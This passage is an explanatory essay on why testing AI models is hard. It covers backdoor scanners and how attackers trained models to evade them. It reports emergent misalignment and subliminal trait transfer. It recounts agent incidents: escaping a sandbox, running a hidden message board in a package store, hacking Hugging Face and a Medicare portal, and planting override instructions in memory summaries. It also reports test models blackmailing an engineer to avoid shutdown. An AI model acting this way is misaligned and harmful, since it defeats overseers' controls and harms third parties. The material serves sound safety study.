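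The scanner relies on three signatures. The first is that backdoored models memorise the doctored examples especially well and can be made to repeat them. The second is a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little, which produces two triangles on a chart of attention. The output also usually becomes much more predictable when the trigger is present. The third is that inexact versions of the trigger can also activate the backdoor, so a scanner can succeed by recovering only part of the phrase.

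To collect the memorised text, the scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and records the output under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It then looks for strings that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each in front of some ordinary prompts, and measures how the model's attention and output change. Microsoft describes the result as a ranked list of likely triggers. The scanner avoids an infeasible search through 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences because it tests only sequences taken from the model's own output.

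Khilar cites results in which the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false positives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the number of clean models as 13. It adds that on a harder task, where the trigger makes a model write varying kinds of insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

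Finding 36 of 41 is a strong result for a method that starts with no hint of the trigger. The evidence on false alarms is weaker because it comes from only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13. A company checking a single model could tolerate some false alarms, but the operator of a public library with thousands of models would need a much more precise estimate of how often they occur.

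Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that it may miss other triggers, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The team tested language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, but not models that also handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

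Other methods compare the suspect model with one the inspector trusts. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect's internal states, or activations, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

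In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The inspectors sorted their prompts into 518 groups of ten, and the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, although its prompts did not meet the trigger condition. This spillover makes the method useful because an inspector who has not guessed the trigger may still come close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight planted backdoors in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On their more sensitive measure, prompts containing the real trigger scored about seven or more standard deviations above ordinary ones in every case.

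The method did less well on behaviour that the team suspected in publicly released models. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, and the sensitive prompts stood out by about five standard deviations in one model but by less than one in the other. Spillover also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. The team deliberately placed a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so the rankings make the method look somewhat better than it is.

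Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the backdoor by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the training also largely destroyed the backdoor, and the trigger worked only 13 per cent of the time. But they tried this on only one backdoor, and they warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

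Khilar's method examines a suspect model without running it. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking the tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because fine-tuned versions of a model tend to change in similar ways. The rankings for two harmless versions that Khilar compared had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score across a few clean fine-tuned models and reports the token that stands out most.

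The token the method picked out belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models of two different designs. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. But the 14 models share only six trigger phrases, and Khilar tested no model with more than half a billion weights. The weights-only approach may not scale easily. Khilar cites another such detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but only a little better than chance at 7 billion.

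The method also failed against an attacker who knew how it worked. Khilar added the detector's score to the training objective as a penalty, at four strengths for each of two trigger phrases. In all eight models, the trigger still worked every time and the method no longer identified it. The attacker gave up nothing to evade detection here, unlike in the Harry Potter case.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods on the same backdoored models, each with 4 billion weights. Their best method takes the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and translates them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word describing the hidden behaviour was among the first ten words listed. For a model that brought up whales after a trigger, the list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and some single letters. Unlike the researchers,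 a real inspector would have to spot the relevant word without knowing what to look for.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In most cases the method correctly ranked the telltale words low for the controls. The exception was the backdoor that made a model stop refusing harmful requests, which they trained in two ways. Refusal words ranked high for both controls. The backdoored model's signal was only slightly stronger than the control's in one version, and equally strong in the other. In that second version, the method had detected that the model's refusals had changed, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

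Finally, Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to hide the whale backdoor. When they trained the model not to favour whale words on ordinary prompts, the word fell from 1st to 8,582nd place under a method that compares outputs, but the best weight-based method still ranked it first. When they shuffled the model's internal units instead, the word fell to 101st place under the weight-based method, but the output comparison still ranked it first. They recommend using both kinds of method. But shuffling doesn't change what the model computes, so an attacker could do it after the same training and would probably evade both. The doctored examples also made up between 20 and 50 per cent of the training data, and a smaller share hidden in a large, legitimate fine-tune might be harder to find.

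### What interpretability offers a tester

These comparisons draw on interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal computations represent. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to recognise when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. The probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time.

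A company could use such a probe as an alarm while its assistant runs. However, the probe reacts only after the trigger arrives, and doesn't reveal the trigger to a tester beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cautions that the probe may fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it.

Interpretability tools show what information an inspector can extract from a model's internal states, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that the model doesn't necessarily use that information. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models of 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers broke the models' internal states down into separate features and could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. The features that detected the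 trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, but suppressing certain other features could stop it.

Finding an unknown trigger is even harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the circumstances that cause a known bad behaviour. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

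For now, interpretability can narrow a tester's search by providing leads, which must then be confirmed by testing the model's behaviour. If a contractor has fine-tuned the password assistant from a public model, the company could compare the two models' weights, read through the words that stand out, and add the odd ones to ordinary password requests to see whether the assistant's decisions change. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise a check of this kind because a word's high rank in the comparison shows only that the model learned to react to it.

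Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one reveals only what changed between them. If the assistant gives out reset links too readily whenever a customer pastes in a long chain of forwarded emails, and the public model already had the same weakness, the comparison won't show it. There may also be no memorised trigger to extract, because nobody planted the failure. Success against backdoors is therefore weak evidence that inspectors could find unplanned failures, which most companies are more likely to have.

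### How the theorems and the scanners can both be right

The theorems and the scanners mostly concern different attackers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies backdoors by how the attacker's secret enters the model. In Goldwasser and colleagues' work, the attacker alters the model directly or controls the random numbers used in training. The attacker in Bogdanov and colleagues' work likewise controls the random numbers. Kaneko also cites a construction by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that writes cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. The scanners were tested on backdoors that models had learned through training.

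Kaneko proves a limit on what an attacker can hide in a model when the secret enters only through the labels on training examples. These labels mark some inputs as triggers and the rest as ordinary. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule that separates the two. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use labels alone to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from examples.

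Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models applied the rule correctly 86 to 94 per cent of the time, and the defenders' models did so 85 to 93 per cent of the time. In the other version, a secret formula combined all 16 numbers, and both sides' models did no better than guessing on new lists. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

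The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which an inspector with only a file of weights does not have. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access does not supply them, so the tester still faces the problem of the three-token calculation. An existing method for guessing triggers produced good enough examples when the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but when it required ten, most runs failed within the 10,000 examples allowed. The theorem removes a cryptographic barrier to working out the rule, but finding the first examples can still be hard.

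A theorem about undetectable backdoors shows that no scanner can catch every backdoor an attacker might build in the models it covers, while a detection rate of 36 out of 41 measures how often one scanner caught the backdoors in a particular collection. The company cannot use either result to estimate how likely its own supplier is to have used either kind of backdoor.

If the company fine-tunes the assistant itself and an outsider can tamper only with the labels in its data, Kaneko's result rules out a cryptographically hidden trigger. If it downloads finished weights from a stranger, the stranger may have written anything into them, and a clean scan mainly makes a familiar, learned backdoor less likely. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure, with random numbers that the client supplies or can check, so that the client doesn't have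 to detect backdoors. They expect this to work when the trainer provides only computing power. It is much harder when the client also pays for expertise, because there may be no agreed procedure to check.

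## Behaviour that nobody designed or expected

The argument's third premise is that learned systems behave in ways that nobody designed or predicted from their training or their parts. Researchers call this emergent behaviour, but they use the term for three different things. A large model may have an ability that smaller ones lack. Training on a narrow task may change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Some behaviour arises only when a model is connected to tools, memory or other agents.

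With emergent behaviour, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, and nobody who knew about the behaviour beforehand. This distinguishes it from programming errors and planted backdoors. If a login form locks accounts after six wrong passwords instead of five because a programmer typed the wrong symbol, she can correct the line to match what she intended. A planted backdoor is intentional, and the person who planted it knows what triggers it.

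### Abilities that appear as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On the tasks it covers, scores stay near the level of guessing as models grow and then rise well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If the company with the password assistant switched to a larger model, the new model might follow requests in a language that neither the old model nor the company's message filter could read.

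Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the answer earns credit only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of credit is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 to 3 to 35 per cent. This looks like a sudden new ability, although the model's per-token accuracy rose by the same amount each time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes exact-match scores jumping while token-level probabilities improve smoothly.

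The smoother metrics also have problems. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5 on average, and one that spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75. The second model looks better, even though both ignore the question. The same paper compares models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its conclusion that abilities appear when the loss falls to a tipping point, and that continuous metrics do not remove this point.

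The dispute continues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks where jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. Other researchers accept the improvement but attribute it to a combination of models' better use of examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

Testers probably don't need to settle whether new abilities appear suddenly. Even if an ability improves smoothly from model to model, only people who thought of it in advance and measured it on several models can anticipate it, and a company that rents one model has usually done neither. All-or-nothing scoring also suits security better than the metrics its critics prefer, because an attacker who needs ten correct steps gains little from a model that gets nine right.

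### Narrow training with wide effects

Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code changed its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Their training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. After fine-tuning on this set, GPT-4o gave harmful answers on other subjects, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and calling for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

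Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. They trained one kind on the same requests with secure answers, and the other on the insecure answers, but with requests that explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither kind became broadly misaligned on the test questions, which suggests that the effect depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code as well as on the code itself.

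Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on incorrect answers became misaligned, but those trained on correct answers to the same questions did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

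Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most effective one corresponded to a "toxic persona", a character the model had presumably learned from its original training text. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it largely suppressed the problem in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with a persona direction extracted before any misaligned model was trained.

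Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and argue that the effect is ordinary, predictable generalisation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal state on each test prompt lay from its average state on the harmful training data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer, both of which probably make the correlation look stronger. Even so, the base models showed almost no such correlation. A tester could use the method to decide which prompts to test, but would need the training data, the original model's internal states and some reason to suspect the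 data.

The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their measure for each is

Δ = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Neither extreme is easy to interpret. The fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched, while the Ministral model also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence.

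The same experiments show that the usual test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight open-ended questions, can miss changes in a model's behaviour. The models trained on insecure code scored zero on the test, although their average Δ for discrimination was 0.18.

Testers can also misjudge repairs. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw recovery after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the team made the lengths similar.

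Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some repairs hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3 per cent when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples. They also re-examined the control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. With GPT-4.1, prompts that mentioned preparing class materials produced misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, a failure that the original tests had not revealed.

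Such a model looks much like one with a backdoor, except that nobody chose the cue. The same thing could happen by accident if a few bad examples get into a large training set, or on purpose if an outsider poisons the data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader of the training data could notice that the code was insecure. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case where the data look entirely harmless, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the animal. When they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers, it tended to name that animal as its favourite.

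In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in more cases than Cloud and colleagues had, but also found that it was fragile. In one model, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent before training to 50.4 per cent after it when the team used the model's standard system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of each conversation) in both training and testing. When they left that prompt out of the test, the share rose to only 12.9 per cent. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small addition to the weights. It is fair to explain the effect as an artefact of LoRA, but this is limited reassurance because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models.

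In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal states in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers learns the same shift, and so the preference for cats. When the team removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, almost none of the preference passed to the student. This mechanism would also explain why the transfer usually fails between different models, which represent the same idea in different ways. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits crossed between models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

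In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more worrying than a fondness for animals from teacher models to students. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and for none with male names. They steered another teacher to tamper with computer chess games in order to cheat. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model before training and at most 7.3 per cent for students of teachers not steered towards cheating.

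In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than text alone. But ordinary text was enough to transfer skill at counting letters. The student's accuracy rose from 27 to 44 per cent, while a control trained on an ordinary model's answers did not improve. So if the company fine-tunes its assistant on conversations that another model wrote, reading them all will not reveal everything the assistant may learn.

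### Agents joined to tools, memory and one another

Other unexpected behaviour appears only in the assembled system. In an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June 2026, the agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the portal refused it some of the information, and the agent got around the restrictions and wrote files to an internal server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. It acknowledged that its models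 "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger case. During training runs, OpenAI had disabled internet access and communication between agents in many of the environments, but the agents could still reach Artifactory, a store of software packages, to install what they needed. In May, one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Agents were soon using the store as a message board, where they shared ways to reach the internet. In July, while attempting a set of 898 hacking exercises, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for solutions. Of the exercises discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

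The agents exploited previously unknown programming errors in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's software, but those errors don't explain why they set up a message board, which nobody had suggested to them. OpenAI believes the behaviour carried over from other training in which it had allowed agents to work together. When OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and wiped the board, agents soon made another by hiding messages in folder names.

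In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Both figures depend on the setup as well as the model, so a company needs to know which setup a supplier tested.

Memory can have similar effects. Long-running agents often summarise their work so they can continue with a fresh prompt. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists 27 summaries in which a research model inserted unrelated instructions, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. A tester who examined only single replies would not see how one session affects the next.

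Routine requests can also lead agents to cause harm. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue doesn't count tasks that went normally, so it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. Many of the best-documented cases also come from developers' internal tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face case were running with reduced safeguards. Even so, agents have surprised expert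 testers. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its own exercises took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, and according to Scientific American, these were more severe than the institute had anticipated.

### What a test plan can still cover

A test plan lists failures that somebody foresaw. The company's testers would certainly check whether the assistant sends reset links to the wrong people, but would be less likely to check whether it leaves notes for other agents in a customer's file.

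Fine-tuning the assistant again can make earlier test results out of date, as the experiments with random seeds suggested. Adding a plugin, such as one that reads order histories, can do the same. A programmer who changes one function in an ordinary program can look up which other parts use it and focus on testing those. Testers have no comparable way to trace the effects of a change through a model's weights, so they should repeat every test, including those that seem unrelated to the change. Ten plugins can be on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Nobody will test them all, but testers can cover the 45 pairs and record what they left out.

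Testers can also write some prompts that imitate the format of the fine-tuning data, such as the layout of old support tickets, because the experiments on conditional misalignment suggest that a hidden failure may appear only with such prompts. They should also run the assistant with the same instructions, filters and permissions that it will have in use. Some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

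Monitoring can catch some behaviour that the test plan omits. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But it had improved those monitors with hindsight, so they may be less effective against the next unexpected behaviour.

### Ordinary software also surprises its makers

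Many of the surprises in these incidents came from conventional programs. Artifactory's flaws were in ordinary code, and OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment that contained it. The fitness-class website lacked a simple check on who could cancel a booking, and a person could have exploited that as easily as an agent did. Conventional programs that each work as designed can also fail when connected to each other.

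The two cases differ mostly in what engineers can do afterwards. The owner of the booking system can add the missing check. OpenAI could close the routes its agents had used, but the tendency to look for such routes remained in the weights. Reducing that tendency takes more training, which may also change other behaviour.

Such behaviour was partly foreseeable. Researchers have known for about a decade that learned systems find unintended ways to score well. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board. A tester could have planned for agents that cheat and share what they find, though she probably would not have guessed that they would do it through a store of software packages.

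## Why attackers can find failures that testers miss

A tester who finds that the password assistant sends reset links to strangers has to work out which messages cause this, how often it happens and what might stop it. The argument's fourth premise is that an attacker can find one such message by trial and error, without knowing why it works.

### Searching with only a score

The attacker needs a model he can query and a way to score how close each attempt came to succeeding, but he doesn't need to know why one wording works better than another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most such attacks share. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results, selects the best and uses them to propose more. Against the password assistant, he might give a flat refusal 0 points, a further security question 4 and an offer to send the link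 9, then keep rewording the highest-scoring messages.

An attacker needs far fewer attempts if each one gets a score showing how close it came. Guessing a particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ attempts without a score. If the score rises whenever one token is right, the attacker can find the tokens one at a time, in at most 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 attempts. A carefully made backdoor trigger doesn't raise the score until every token is right, but an assistant's ordinary weaknesses probably often allow a gradual search, because a reply can be more or less reluctant.

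How an attacker searches depends on his access. With the weights, he can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would alter the score. Without them, he can make random changes and keep the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests someone might do this to get a malicious file past a detector. He can also have a language model suggest the changes, or train one on the scores so that its suggestions improve. Nasr and colleagues find gradients unreliable for text, where small changes of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Gradient searches can also take many queries. One well-known method makes 512 at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a string of 20 tokens.

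Testers can run the same loop, often with better access than attackers. But an attacker knows what he wants, so he has his own test oracle. A tester has to guess what attackers will want and devise a score for each guess. Attackers can also keep searching for as long as the product is in use, and the tester's results may help them. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, warn that a record of a model's biases and corner cases can guide later attacks, so the company has reason to guard its test reports.

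### Adversarial examples

Researchers studied this kind of search in image classifiers long before chatbots. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In a well-known 2014 example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made a faint change to a picture that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, and the network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

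They explained the effect as many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A small colour photograph has about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.

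If a tester moves every number by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about √150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04. The attacker's change moves the score nearly 400 times as far, though a person would hardly notice either change. A tester could try random noise indefinitely without finding the change that an attacker can find with one gradient calculation.

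Adversarial examples also transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that images made to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different images. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used this to attack a classifier they could reach only through an online service. They sent it images, trained a substitute model on its answers, and made adversarial examples against the substitute. The online classifier misclassified 84 per cent of them.

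Researchers had been making adversarial examples for about six years when Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed an influential explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain patterns that really do predict the right label but that people don't notice. For a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

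E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging small change *δ* available to him:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0.

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards a model for using such a feature because it measures only accuracy.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new network trained only on this set correctly classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test photographs, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The labels matched nothing in the pictures except the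 faint alterations, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

This would also explain transfer, since models trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features, but it doesn't account for every adversarial example. In a published reply, Nakkiran constructed examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others and were no use for training a new network. Some adversarial examples therefore appear to be just defects in a particular model. An attacker can use either kind without knowing why it works.

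### Repairing a failure that nobody can explain

In ordinary software, a programmer can correct the faulty line. With a learned model, developers usually collect inputs that caused the failure, pair them with better answers and train the model further. They cannot tell from the weights whether they have removed the cause or only taught the model to handle cases like the ones they collected.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair of this kind at Anthropic. Tests had placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of the model behaving well in similar scenarios. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the transcripts also showed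 the model reasoning about its values. However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because developers lose a test that could detect the problem, even though most of the problem remains.

Training on text less like the test worked better. The team used conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma. They got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

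These experiments concern a model's own conduct, with no attacker involved. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak, a message that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, but an attacker can still look for variants of that message. Nasr and colleagues attacked three defences that involve training models on known attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had let through only 2 per cent of the attacks in a fixed public test, but when they searched for attacks that would get past it, they succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Their attacks on the other two succeeded every time.

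### What a clean test run shows

Suppose the company sends its repaired assistant a thousand test messages and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

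because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a thousand clean trials still allow a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need three million clean trials.

Sifakis puts the standard for safety-critical tasks at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and considers it currently impossible to reach with AI components. By the rule of three, demonstrating it through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one machine. Nobody could test an aircraft's control computer for that long either, but its engineers also rely on proofs and on their knowledge of how it works. The company has neither for its assistant's decisions.

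The rule assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If she notices only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. It also assumes that the test messages are a random sample of the messages the assistant will receive, and an attacker breaks this assumption on purpose. Suppose the assistant fails on one customer message in 100,000, always because of forwarded emails in a certain layout. A test with a thousand ordinary messages has a 99 per cent chance of missing this failure, and the limit of 0.3 per cent is correct for ordinary customers. But an attacker who has found the layout will use it every time, and the assistant will fail on 100 per cent of his messages.

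An attacker can also keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repetition on five fairly small models, using 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when each was sampled once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when each was sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

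An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many answers per request, even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63 per cent of the requests as failures. Its error rate was probably lower, because it flagged far fewer of Olmo's requests, but some of the increase may still be false alarms.

Real attempts are often not independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US agency NIST, covers attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads. When CAISI tried attacks with five different malicious goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, even an attack that worked one time in ten would have had a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least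 once. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time in some situations. Testers need to measure repeated attempts directly, because a formula that assumes independence can greatly overstate what repetition achieves.

### The search for a coverage measure

Since almost any message runs nearly all of a model's code, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017 as a replacement for statement coverage. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number. For a set of test inputs *T* and a chosen threshold *t*,

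neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one input in *T*) / (all neurons).

A tester can automatically compute which neurons her tests have activated and look for inputs that activate the rest, but it's less clear what she gains. If no test has run a line of code, the tests could not have revealed a fault in that line. But a neuron usually contributes to many behaviours, in combination with thousands of others, so she learns very little about the other combinations from seeing it active once.

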